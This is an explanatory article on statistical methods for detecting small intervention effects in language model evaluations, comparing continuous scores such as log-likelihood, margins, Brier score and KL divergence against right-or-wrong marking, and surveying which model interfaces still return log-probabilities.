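# Outcome Measures for Detecting Small Effects in Language Model Evaluation

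## What does it mean to detect a small effect in a language model?

An evaluation of a language model consists of a set of questions and a rule for scoring the model's responses. Developers use evaluations to compare models. Researchers also use them to find out what a change to a single model does, such as rewording the prompt, training on different texts or editing the model's internal activity while it runs. Many such changes shift the probabilities of the possible answers only slightly, and the most probable answer usually stays the same. Whether the shift is visible in the results depends on what the researcher records for each question. The probability of the correct answer usually changes, even though the model's answer is usually still marked the same, right or wrong.

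### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. This gives each token's probability of coming next, and the probabilities add up to 1.

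To produce an answer, software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the draw. Low values concentrate the draws on the most probable token, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. Under sampling, the same model gets a slightly different score each time. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, put this variation at roughly 1% of the score for models run at their recommended settings. Greedy decoding does not quite remove the variation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that computers round after every addition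 and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so the hardware or even the batch in which a request runs can change the output at temperature zero.

One can also test a model without having it generate text. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their widely used evaluation library does this. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", the reference answer is "Canberra", and the tokenizer splits the answer into "Can" and "berra". The library joins the prompt and answer into one text and runs the model over it once. Because the model computes a next-token distribution at every position in parallel, this single pass gives the probability of "Can" after the prompt, say 0.25, and the probability of "berra" after the prompt plus "Can", say 0.80. The probability of the whole answer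 is their product, 0.20. In practice, one adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead, −1.39 and −0.22, to get −1.61. This sum is the log-likelihood of the reference answer, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

Scoring a reference answer involves no sampling, so chance enters only through rounding. The same pass also shows whether greedy decoding would have produced that answer, which happens exactly when each of its tokens is the most likely one at its position. For a multiple-choice question, the library scores every option this way and treats the most likely one as the model's choice. The main obstacle is that many commercial interfaces do not expose log-probabilities at all, as Biderman and colleagues note.

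### One question, before and after a change

Suppose a researcher now adds a sentence to the prompt, perhaps a reminder that capitals are not always the largest cities. The numbers below are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Sydney" | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Probability of "Can" as the first token | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Probability of "berra" after "Can" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "Canberra" | 0.20 | 0.24 |
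| Log-likelihood of "Canberra" (nats) | −1.61 | −1.43 |
| Greedy answer | Sydney | Sydney |
| Mark | 0 | 0 |

The correct answer has become a fifth more probable, but the model still answers "Sydney", so accuracy, which is the share of questions with a mark of 1, does not change. Sampling one random answer before the change and one after it hardly helps, because both are wrong about 61% of the time, and the pair then looks the same as if the extra sentence did nothing.

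The sentence has an effect on this item, which is what the researcher wanted to know. The effect does not help a user who asked for the capital, and a higher probability for the reference answer does not always mean a better model.

### The vocabulary of effects and errors

The question about Australia and its reference answer together form an item. The extra sentence is an intervention, a deliberate change whose consequences the researcher wants to measure. The outcome measure is the number the researcher records for each item, here either the mark (0) or the log-likelihood (−1.61). The effect is the difference that the intervention makes to the outcome measure. On this item, it is +0.18 nats in log-likelihood and zero in accuracy. Researchers normally want to know the average effect over all items of a given kind, most of which they will never test.

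Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. A different draw would have given a different average, and the standard error measures the typical size of such differences. For independent items, it equals the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. In Miller's illustration, a fictional model that scores 65.5% on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 problems has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.4 points, on either side of the score. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, the standard error is about 3 points. Biderman and colleagues complain that people still advertise small gains on benchmarks of that size, even though the gains might disappear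 if the answers were sampled again.

Significance testing is meant to avoid mistaking noise for an effect. The researcher starts from the null hypothesis that the intervention does nothing and asks how often noise alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If the answer is below a limit fixed beforehand, usually 5%, the result counts as significant. Kübler and colleagues note that the 5% has no deeper meaning. When they stored some of the intermediate results of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model at lower precision, its accuracy over several benchmarks fell by 0.79%. They compared the two versions item by item and found that the probability of such a result without any real loss was less than 2 in 100,000.

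The opposite mistake is to overlook an effect that exists. Power is the probability of detecting such an effect, so a study with 80% power to detect a one-point gain will miss a true gain of that size one time in five. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which presents a toolkit for comparing language systems, notes that researchers in the field rarely calculate power, although it is standard to do so in psychology and clinical trials. Low power also distorts the effects that studies do detect. When noise is large relative to the effect, only overestimates reach statistical significance. Card and colleagues (2020) therefore warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that significant improvements from small samples will tend to exaggerate the true effect or even reverse its sign.

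The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a given power, commonly 80%. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests whether emotive narratives change how often a model approves a request. Its minimum detectable effect was more than 40 percentage points for a single condition with 20 repetitions, but about 2.2 points when all 14,618 decisions were pooled.

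### A running example

The later calculations use a hypothetical evaluation in which each item has two possible answers, one correct and one wrong. The margin for an item is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. At a margin of 0 the two answers are equally probable, at +3 nats the correct one is about twenty times as probable as the wrong one, and at −3 nats the reverse is true. The model picks the more probable answer, so it is right whenever the margin is above zero.

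Across items, the margin is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 nats. The model therefore gets half of the items right, and on most items the margin is large in one direction or the other. The intervention raises the margin by 0.1 nat on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across items. For simplicity, these shifts are also normally distributed and are independent of the item's initial margin. The intervention lowers the margin on about 37% of items.

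For an item at even odds, a shift of 0.1 nat raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.500 to 0.525. Over the whole population, accuracy rises from 50.0% to 51.3%. Out of 1,000 items, about 23 should go from wrong to right and about 10 from right to wrong. The other 967 or so are scored the same as before, even though nearly all of their margins have moved. Almost every item whose score changes started with a margin within one nat of zero, because the shifts are too small to move a larger margin across zero.

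The figures 3, 0.1 and 0.3 are made up, but the mechanism behind them has been observed in real models. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found that its answers changed mostly on questions where the two best options had been close in probability. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) gives the most systematic evidence, from 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. The number of token choices that changed under a small disturbance depended on how many positions had a gap near zero between the two leading tokens. Compression pushed these gaps down about as often as up, whereas the intervention in the running example slightly favours the correct answer, and that is the effect one wants to detect.

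Felicio also reports that in the 16-bit format most models run in, logits can only take values in steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats. A true shift of 0.1 nat on a single item can therefore disappear in rounding or appear more than twice its true size. Felicio recomputed the model's final layer at 32-bit precision before analysing margins, which is probably worth doing in any study of effects this small.

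### Why researchers look for effects this small

Researchers often make many small changes to a model and have to measure the effect of each one. In an ablation study, for example, they remove parts of a model one at a time to see what each part contributes. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) covers more than 84 conditions per model, and each condition requires another run of the evaluation. To reduce the computation, the study cut GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 100 items for some conditions and 50 for others. With 50 items and an accuracy near one half, the standard error of a single score is about 7 percentage points. Scores this imprecise can identify the parts whose removal makes the model collapse, but they can't reliably rank parts that each contribute a point or two.

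Choosing training data raises the same problem at greater expense. Training a large model on every candidate collection of texts would cost too much, so developers train small models on each and compare those. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, did this with 25 collections and checked the results against models with one billion parameters. Ranking the collections by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would do better at the larger size in about 80% of pairs. One obstacle to better predictions is that small models often score no better than chance, as they do on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models. Another is that results vary between training runs. When Magnusson and colleagues repeated the training of their largest models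 with different random seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some collections. Adding test items does not reduce this variation, whatever the outcome measure.

Not every continuous score works as a replacement, either. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that a small model's ability to predict generic text correlates poorly with its later performance on tasks.

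Side effects are a third reason. Someone who adds a steering vector (a direction added to the model's internal activations) to make a model more polite will want to know whether it has also become worse at arithmetic. The best-documented case is quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Dutta and colleagues compared six quantisation schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy always stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong, with nearly equal numbers switching in each direction. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in public evaluation records. In 145 comparisons the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

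Researchers disagree about how much to read into such switches. Dutta and colleagues concluded that accuracy is not sufficient for judging compression. Kübler and colleagues object that answers also switch when nobody has altered the model, and that a drop in accuracy of as little as 0.3% can be strong evidence of damage with proper statistics. Both seem right. Accuracy can reveal small losses, given enough items and an item-by-item comparison, but a model can also change in other ways. Helcig and colleagues could keep benchmark accuracy within its normal variation at as few as 3.3 bits per parameter, but they needed 5 to 6 bits to keep the model's next-token probabilities practically the same.

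The claim that an intervention has no effect is the most demanding to support. Failing to find a difference does not establish that there is none, since a small enough study fails to find anything. The claim needs a tolerance, fixed in advance, and evidence that the true difference lies within it. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated such a tolerance beforehand. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories carry over between models, reports its own null result more candidly. The observed effect was 0.009 on the study's scale, and the minimum detectable effect was about 0.033. The result is at least as consistent with a real effect too small to detect as with no effect, and detecting an effect of the observed size would take a sample ten to fifteen times as large.

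## Which continuous scores can be read from a model, and how are they computed?

The common continuous scores all start from a model's next-token probabilities, and most of them need only one pass over the prompt and the answer. They differ in whether they use logarithms, what they divide by and which other answers they include. These choices determine which items contribute most to the average effect, and an intervention can appear to help on one reasonable score but not on another.

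In another hypothetical example, the prompt is "The metal with the highest melting point is", the reference answer is "tungsten" and the rival answer is "iron". The tokenizer splits "tungsten" into "t", "ung" and "sten" and keeps "iron" whole. Before the intervention, the three tokens of "tungsten" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95, and "iron" has 0.40. The intervention raises the probability of "t" to 0.35, lowers that of "iron" to 0.38 and does not change those of "ung" and "sten". Including the space in front of each word, "tungsten" is 9 bytes long and "iron" is 5.

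### Eight scores for one answer

In the table, m is the number of tokens in the reference answer and B is its length in bytes. P is the probability of the whole reference answer, R is that of the rival, and ln is the natural logarithm. The changes were calculated from unrounded values.

| Score | Formula | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, L | sum of ln(token probability) | −1.478 | −1.324 | +0.154 |
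| Mean per token | L / m | −0.493 | −0.441 | +0.051 |
| Bits per byte | −L / (B × ln 2) | 0.237 | 0.212 | −0.025 |
| Probability, P | e^L | 0.228 | 0.266 | +0.038 |
| Probability normalised over the options | P / (P + R) | 0.363 | 0.412 | +0.049 |
| Margin | ln P − ln R | −0.562 | −0.357 | +0.205 |
| Brier score | (1 − P / (P + R))² | 0.406 | 0.346 | −0.060 |
| KL divergence from the unmodified model | sum of p × ln(p / q) | 0 | 0.0059 | +0.0059 |

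"Iron" stays more probable than "tungsten", so the mark is 0 both times. The eight changes are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. A score's sensitivity depends on how large its change is relative to its random variation.

Several rows contain the same information in different forms. Perplexity, a popular score for long texts, is e raised to minus the mean log-probability per token. Here it is 1.64 before the intervention and 1.55 after it. With two options, the normalised probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)). When both answers are single tokens, the margin equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax function divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum, which cancels in the ratio.

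The Brier score is the squared difference between the normalised probability of the correct option and 1, so lower is better. With more than two options, the score is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. With two options, this sum is exactly twice the figure in the table, so a study should state which version it uses.

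Unlike the other scores, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence needs no reference answer. It compares the whole distribution before the intervention, p, with the distribution after it, q. At the first position of the example, "t" goes from 0.30 to 0.35, "iron" from 0.40 to 0.38 and all other tokens together from 0.30 to 0.27. The three terms are −0.0462, +0.0205 and +0.0316, which add up to 0.0059 nats. A real calculation has one term for every token in the vocabulary, and grouping tokens as we did here can lower the result but cannot raise it. A real calculation also adds the divergences at later positions, which are zero here because the intervention changed the probabilities only at the first position.

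A KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions changed, but not whether they improved. It can help find side effects that nobody thought to write questions about. Because it can't fall below zero, random disturbances don't cancel out when a researcher averages over positions. Comparing two runs of the unmodified model on different hardware may give a small positive value, which is the proper baseline.

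The full calculation also requires both models to use the same tokenizer. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) avoids this requirement with an approximation from earlier work by Oyama and colleagues. For each of many fixed texts, one takes the difference between the log-likelihoods under the two models. Half the variance of these differences approximates the KL divergence. The paper used 10,000 texts to compare a 124-million-parameter model with models from an unrelated family. In the tungsten example, half the variance of the log-probability differences at the first position is 0.0057 nats, close to the exact value of 0.0059.

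### What dividing by length does

Every additional token adds a negative term, or at best zero, to the log-likelihood, so longer answers tend to score lower. This matters when a researcher ranks options against each other. By log-likelihood, the wrong answer "iron" (−0.916) beats the correct answer "tungsten" (−1.478). Normalising by length reverses the ranking, and the same model is then marked correct. "Tungsten" scores −0.493 per token against −0.916 for "iron", and 0.237 bits per byte against 0.264, where lower is better.

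Besides normalizing by tokens or bytes, Biderman and colleagues list a third option, which subtracts the log-likelihood of the same answer after an empty or neutral prompt such as "Answer:". This measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. Suppose the neutral prompt gives "iron" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "tungsten" 1 in 100,000. The question then adds 6.0 nats to "iron" and 10.0 to "tungsten", so "tungsten" again scores higher. If an intervention rewords the question, the subtracted term stays constant and cancels when the two versions are compared. A steering vector also acts on the neutral prompt, so the change in the corrected score is the effect on the question minus the effect on the neutral prompt.

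Length matters less when comparing the same reference answer before and after an intervention, because dividing by the answer's token count cannot change the direction of the effect on that item. It does change how much each item contributes to the average, which can reverse the direction of the average effect. Suppose an intervention raises the log-likelihood of a 3-token answer by 0.15 nats and lowers that of a 30-token answer by 0.30 nats. The average change in log-likelihood is −0.075 nats. Per token, the changes are +0.05 and −0.01, which average +0.02.

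Bits per byte is ambiguous in the same way. A researcher can calculate it for each item and average the results, or divide total bits by total bytes, as Biderman and colleagues do for collections of documents. The second method gives long answers more weight. Summed log-likelihood is suited to testing whether complete answers have become more probable. If a few long answers would otherwise dominate, averaging each item's bits per byte is probably better. The researcher should choose the measure before looking at the results.

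Bytes have a clear advantage over tokens because their count does not depend on the tokenizer. If another model splits "tungsten" into two tokens and gives it the same probability of 0.228, its mean per token is −0.739 instead of −0.493, while its bits per byte stay at 0.237. This problem mostly disappears within a single model, but tokenization can still affect scores at the boundary between prompt and answer. Biderman and colleagues explain that most tokenizers do not guarantee the same split when a prompt and answer are tokenized separately as when they are joined. A prompt that ends in a space can force a sequence of tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Their library moves such spaces to the start of the answer. Anyone comparing two wordings of a prompt should check that both end in the same way, since a stray space could easily shift the score by more than the effect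 under study.

Reference texts longer than the model's context window have to be scored in pieces. Biderman and colleagues describe a document of 4,500 tokens and a model that can read 2,048 at a time. Cutting the document into separate chunks takes little computation, but the first tokens of each chunk have almost no context and are harder to predict. Overlapping windows reduce this problem but require more computation. The problem affects both conditions of an experiment equally, though an intervention that affects the use of distant context will look weaker than it is.

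### Answers with more than one correct wording

A log-likelihood covers one exact string. Tungsten is also called wolfram, and a model might write "Tungsten" with a capital letter or begin with "The metal is". The probability of a correct answer is spread over all of these. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) calls this problem surface form competition and tries to limit it by keeping the prompt format consistent, putting a space before each answer as in ordinary text, and repeating the test with other response formats.

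If the acceptable wordings are known, one can score each and add up the probabilities. Suppose "tungsten" has a probability of 0.228 and "wolfram" has a probability of 0.040. The total is 0.268, and its logarithm is −1.317. An intervention then makes the model's language slightly more old-fashioned, so "tungsten" falls to 0.200 and "wolfram" rises to 0.068. The log-likelihood of "tungsten" falls by 0.131 nats, even though the total probability of a correct answer is still 0.268. Averaging the two log-likelihoods would be worse than adding the probabilities, because the average rises whenever a rare synonym becomes a little less rare.

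Adding the probabilities of several answers only works if the answers exclude each other. The probability of "tungsten" covers every text that begins with that word, including "tungsten carbide", which is a compound and a wrong answer. Scoring the full stop or line break that ends the answer removes such continuations, but it also adds a token to the score, so an intervention that changes the model's punctuation will show up as an effect on its answers.

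Some outcomes have no correct answer, such as how strongly a model agrees with a statement. Katz ends the prompt just before a rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9, reads the probability of each number, and takes the most probable rating as the model's response. Entropy, the probability-weighted average of −ln(probability) over the ratings, measures how uncertain the model is. For small interventions, the mean rating is likely to be more useful than the most probable one. Moving 5% of the total probability from 3 to 4 raises the mean by 0.05 but usually doesn't change which rating is most probable. Entropy is a poor measure of correctness because it ignores which option is right. In the tungsten example, it rises from 0.655 to 0.678 nats as "tungsten" becomes more probable, because the probabilities of the two options become more equal.

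### Holding the rival answer fixed

The margin depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. Using the same wrong answer throughout makes sense if the item has only two options or the experiment concerns one particular error. For an open question, the researcher could instead use the most probable wrong answer in each condition. The two methods can give quite different results.

Suppose an intervention leaves the probability of the correct answer, "tungsten", at 0.228, halves that of "iron" to 0.20 and raises that of "osmium" from almost nothing to 0.40. The margin over "iron" rises from −0.562 to +0.131, which wrongly suggests that the model now gives the right answer. The margin over the strongest wrong answer stays at −0.562, because "osmium" has replaced "iron" at the same probability, so this margin agrees with whether the answer is marked right or wrong. A margin over a fixed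 rival measures the same contrast throughout and changes smoothly, which makes it easier to trace to a cause inside the model, and one study of individual neurons keeps the rival answer fixed. Reporting the log-likelihood of "tungsten" alongside the fixed-rival margin would reveal the problem here, because the log-likelihood stays at −1.478.

The margin also stays the same when both answers become less probable by the same factor. If an intervention makes the model open most of its replies with an apology, "tungsten" and "iron" could both become a hundred times less probable. The margin, the normalised probability and the Brier score over the two options would not change, but the log-likelihood would fall by 4.6 nats.

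### How each score responds to a small shift

The same change inside a model can produce a large or a tiny change in a score, depending on how probable the correct answer already was. The odds of an answer with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are their logarithm. Suppose an intervention adds a small amount d to the log-odds. Because p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), the slope of p with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), so the probability rises by about p(1 − p)d. The slope of the log-probability, ln p, with respect to p is 1/p, so the log-probability rises by about (1 − p)d.

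The next table shows the results for d = 0.1, assuming the intervention changes the probabilities of all wrong answers in the same proportion. The margin then moves by the full d whichever rival one picks.

| Score | Approximate change | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | d | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Log-probability | (1 − p)d | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Probability | p(1 − p)d | 0.00099 | 0.025 | 0.00099 |
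| Brier score | −2p(1 − p)²d | −0.0020 | −0.025 | −0.00002 |
| KL divergence | p(1 − p)d² / 2 | 0.00005 | 0.00125 | 0.00005 |

The approximations work well for shifts of this size and somewhat larger ones. In the tungsten example, the log-odds rise by 0.205. The formulas predict gains of 0.036 in probability and 0.158 in log-probability, and the actual gains are 0.038 and 0.154.

Probability changes little near 0 or 1 when the log-odds shift. If the log-odds of an answer at 1% rise by d = 0.1, its probability rises by less than 0.001, while its log-probability rises by almost 0.1. This is the main argument for using logarithms on hard items, where the correct answer is still improbable. Logarithms have no such advantage on easy items. At 99%, the same shift changes both scores by about 0.001 and the Brier score by about a fiftieth of that. Someone studying rare failures in a reliable model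 should therefore score the failure instead of the success. The log-probability of a wrong answer, ln(1 − p), changes by −pd, which is −0.099 at p = 0.99.

Logarithmic scores are sensitive to small changes in the probability of improbable answers. An answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to two in a billion gains 0.69 nats, as much as one that rises from 40% to 80%. A few items with such improbable answers can dominate an average, even though no user would notice the change. Probability and the Brier score give these items almost no weight. The KL divergence depends on the square of the shift, so halving d cuts it to a quarter, and the effect of a very small intervention may fall below the baseline from rounding.

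The same slopes scale both the effect and random disturbances in the log-odds, so a score that shrinks the effect also shrinks part of the noise. The slopes alone therefore don't determine which score needs the fewest items.

### Answers that follow sampled reasoning

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the probability of the answer depends on that trace. The overall probability of the reference answer is its average probability across all possible traces, weighted by the probability of each trace. There are too many traces to compute this exactly, so researchers sample some of them, compute the probability of the reference answer after each, and take the average.

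Suppose there are only four traces, all equally probable, and the reference answer's probabilities after them are 0.90, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.01. The average probability is 0.39, and its logarithm is −0.94. Averaging the four logarithms instead gives −2.05. The average of the logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the gap widens as the answer's probability varies more between traces.

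The two scores can also move in opposite directions. Suppose an intervention lowers the first probability from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises the last from 0.01 to 0.05. The average probability falls to 0.375 and its logarithm to −0.98, while the average of the logs rises to −1.68. A user who asks once is now less likely to get the right answer, so the log of the average tracks the user's chance of success. The average of the logs mostly reflects how low the probability is on the worst traces. That might be of interest, but reporting it as "the log-likelihood of the answer" will mislead readers.

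Sampling also brings back the noise that scoring a fixed answer had removed. Sampling a trace and then an answer gives a mark with a variance of 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.238. Reading the answer's probability after the trace, instead of drawing an answer, reduces the variance to 0.141. The remaining variance comes from the choice of trace, and only more traces can reduce it. With 100 traces, the average probability still has a standard error of 0.038, or nearly 0.1 nat on the logarithmic scale. Models often state their answer at the end of the reasoning, which pushes the final probability close to 0 or 1, so reading it reduces the variance very little.

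Taking the logarithm of an average from a few traces also introduces a bias. In this example, ten traces give a value about 0.05 nats too low on average. The bias cancels between conditions only if the traces vary equally in both, so an intervention that merely makes the reasoning more uniform would look like an improvement.

Researchers can avoid most of this noise by sampling traces once from the unmodified model, then scoring the reference answer after those same traces with and without the intervention. This isolates the effect on the step from finished reasoning to answer. It misses any effect on the reasoning itself, which is probably the larger part of the effect for many interventions.

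### Which models still return log-probabilities

Scoring a reference answer through someone else's server requires an interface that accepts the answer as input and returns the log-probability of each of its tokens. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, the server must offer a completions endpoint, which continues raw text; a chat endpoint is not sufficient. The server must also support an option for returning log-probabilities and an "echo" option that includes the input text in the response. The researcher needs the model's tokenizer to work out where the question ends and the answer begins. NVIDIA's example runs an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on vLLM, a program for serving models on one's own hardware. Researchers can therefore get the necessary access to downloadable models by hosting them themselves.

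Leading commercial models may not provide log-probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove all log-probability options from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the family, do not have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so log-probabilities should remain available for these three when they answer without reasoning.

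Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the log-probability field in its responses empty. It also does not return the model's reasoning, so researchers cannot use it to score answers after a fixed set of reasoning traces.

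Google has removed access to log-probabilities in its newer Gemini models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that the Gemini interface on Google's cloud platform would return the log-probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. A year or so later, the forum user J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models. A reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users described requests that had worked until that day and then returned an error. A study that relies on such a feature may become impossible to repeat at short notice.

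Even a list of top alternatives provides less information than a full likelihood score. It gives the probability of a single-token reference answer only if that answer is on the list. Otherwise, we know only that the answer's probability is below that of the lowest entry. For an answer of several tokens, the list at the second position is useful only if the model generated the correct first token.

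Without log-probabilities, the most direct substitute is to ask the same question many times and count the correct answers. Their share estimates the probability that a single pass would have shown, averaged over any reasoning traces. Detecting the rise from 0.228 to 0.266 on the tungsten item with 80% power would take about 2,000 answers per condition. Spreading the samples over many items reduces the number needed per item, but sampling still can't reliably estimate the probability of improbable answers. An answer with a probability of 1% fails to appear in 100 samples more than a third of the time, and the logarithm of the resulting estimate, zero, is undefined. Biderman and colleagues add that generated answers also vary with the format of the prompt and the rules for extracting the answer from the text.

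The counts from this method estimate the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1. For Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic's layer rejects any lower temperature with an error. The layer also returns only one answer per request, so 2,000 samples take 2,000 requests.

Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence, but Katz cites evidence that stated confidence often differs from the underlying probabilities, so a shift in one does not establish a shift in the other. For many experiments, the best alternative is to run the same intervention on a downloadable model, where all eight scores are available. The result holds for that model, but checking whether it carries over to a commercial one requires a separate test with sampled answers.

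## How much information is lost by marking answers right or wrong?

An evaluation that records only right or wrong can lose information in two ways. If the software samples an answer, the mark depends partly on chance. Even when chance plays no part, the mark doesn't show how close the model came to giving the other answer. Avoiding the first loss takes almost no extra effort when log-probabilities are available. Avoiding the second takes more care, because a continuous score can measure something different from the mark, and for some kinds of data, right-or-wrong marking requires fewer items to detect an effect.

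### Sampling an answer instead of reading its probability

Miller illustrates the first loss with an evaluation in which the model answers in a single token. The probability p of the correct answer varies between items, with every value from 0 to 1 equally common. If the researcher samples one answer per item, about half of the marks will be 1 and half 0, so the variance of a mark is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

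Recording p itself gives the same average, 1/2, with less variance. The variance of p is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Right-or-wrong marks have a variance of 1/4, so recording p gives the same precision with a third of the items. The difference, 1/6, is the average of p(1 − p), the variance that the draw adds on each item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and calls the variance from the choice of items data noise. Averaging many samples per item brings the variance close to 1/12 but can't bring it lower.

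How much reading the probabilities reduces the variance depends on the mix of items. If the model is almost certain of its answer on every item, rightly or wrongly, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the variance barely falls. In the running example, where the margins have a standard deviation of 3 nats, p(1 − p) averages 0.115, so reading the probabilities cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.135, or by 46%.

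Setting the temperature to zero also removes the draw, but Miller advises against it. In the uniform example, the model would then always answer correctly when p is above 1/2 and never when p is below it. Half of the items would be marked 1 and half 0, so the variance would be 1/4 again. Prediction noise would be gone, but data noise would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, and asking the same questions again couldn't reduce it because the model would repeat its answers.

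In Miller's second example, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 1/27. At temperature zero, the model correctly answers every item whose probability exceeds 1/2, which is three quarters of them, and the variance rises about fivefold to 3/16. Sampling a single answer per item would have given a slightly higher variance, 2/9. But lowering the temperature also changes the quantity being measured, as the model's accuracy rises from 67% to 75%. For a researcher whose users run the model at temperature zero, 75% is the correct figure. Miller's objection applies to anyone who lowers the temperature only to reduce noise.

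### Cutting a score at a threshold

With two options, marking the greedy answer right or wrong keeps only the sign of the margin. This is dichotomisation, which medical statisticians have argued about for decades. Clinical trials often measure something continuous, such as weight, and then classify each patient as a "responder" or "non-responder" by whether the change passes a threshold.

To calculate the loss, suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that the two conditions use separate groups of items, and that the intervention raises every score by a small amount d. If the researcher compares means, the effect is d and the variance per item is 1, so the required number of items is proportional to 1/d².

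Now suppose the researcher only records whether each score exceeds a threshold c, given in standard deviations from the mean, and call the share beyond it p. The shift carries across the threshold only those items that were within d below it. Their share is about φ(c)d, where φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at c. The variance of the mark is p(1 − p), so the required number of items is now proportional to p(1 − p) / (φ(c)²d²). Dividing this by the requirement for means cancels d:

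ratio of sample sizes = p(1 − p) / φ(c)²

At c = 0, this is 0.25 / 0.159, or 1.57. This agrees well with a table in a medical paper, *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* (Snapinn and Jiang, 2007), which gives the number of patients needed for 90% power when the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations. Comparing means takes 526 patients per group.

| Threshold c | Share beyond it | Ratio from the formula | Patients per group, comparing rates | Ratio to 526 |
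|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.57 | 827 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.28 | 1,204 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7.63 | 4,053 | 7.71 |

The formula is an approximation for small effects, and it understates how much information is lost by dichotomising when effects are large. Snapinn and Jiang calculate that detecting a difference of a full standard deviation takes 21 patients per group when comparing means, but 34, 53 and 200 when comparing rates at the same thresholds, the last more than nine times as many.

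If a benchmark's margins are normally distributed, the formula implies that marking answers right or wrong loses the least information when the model gets half of the items right. The ratio rises to 2.3 at an accuracy of 84%, 4.5 at 95% and 7.6 at 97.7%, and it is the same at accuracies of 16%, 5% and 2.3%. Marks are therefore particularly poor at detecting small effects on benchmarks where the model gets nearly every item right or nearly every item wrong.

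Published rules of thumb for how much larger a sample must be when scores are split in two don't all match. An appendix to the survey study *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) derives the increase from the correlation between a normal score and its split at the median, which is 0.798. Squaring this gives 0.637, so the split loses 36% of the information, and making up for the loss takes 1/0.637 times as many observations, or 57% more. Wason, McMenamin and Dodd (2020), in *Analysis of responder-based endpoints*, say the sample must be at least 35% larger. They probably mistook the share of information lost for the increase in sample size, since Snapinn and Jiang's 827 patients are 57% more than 526.

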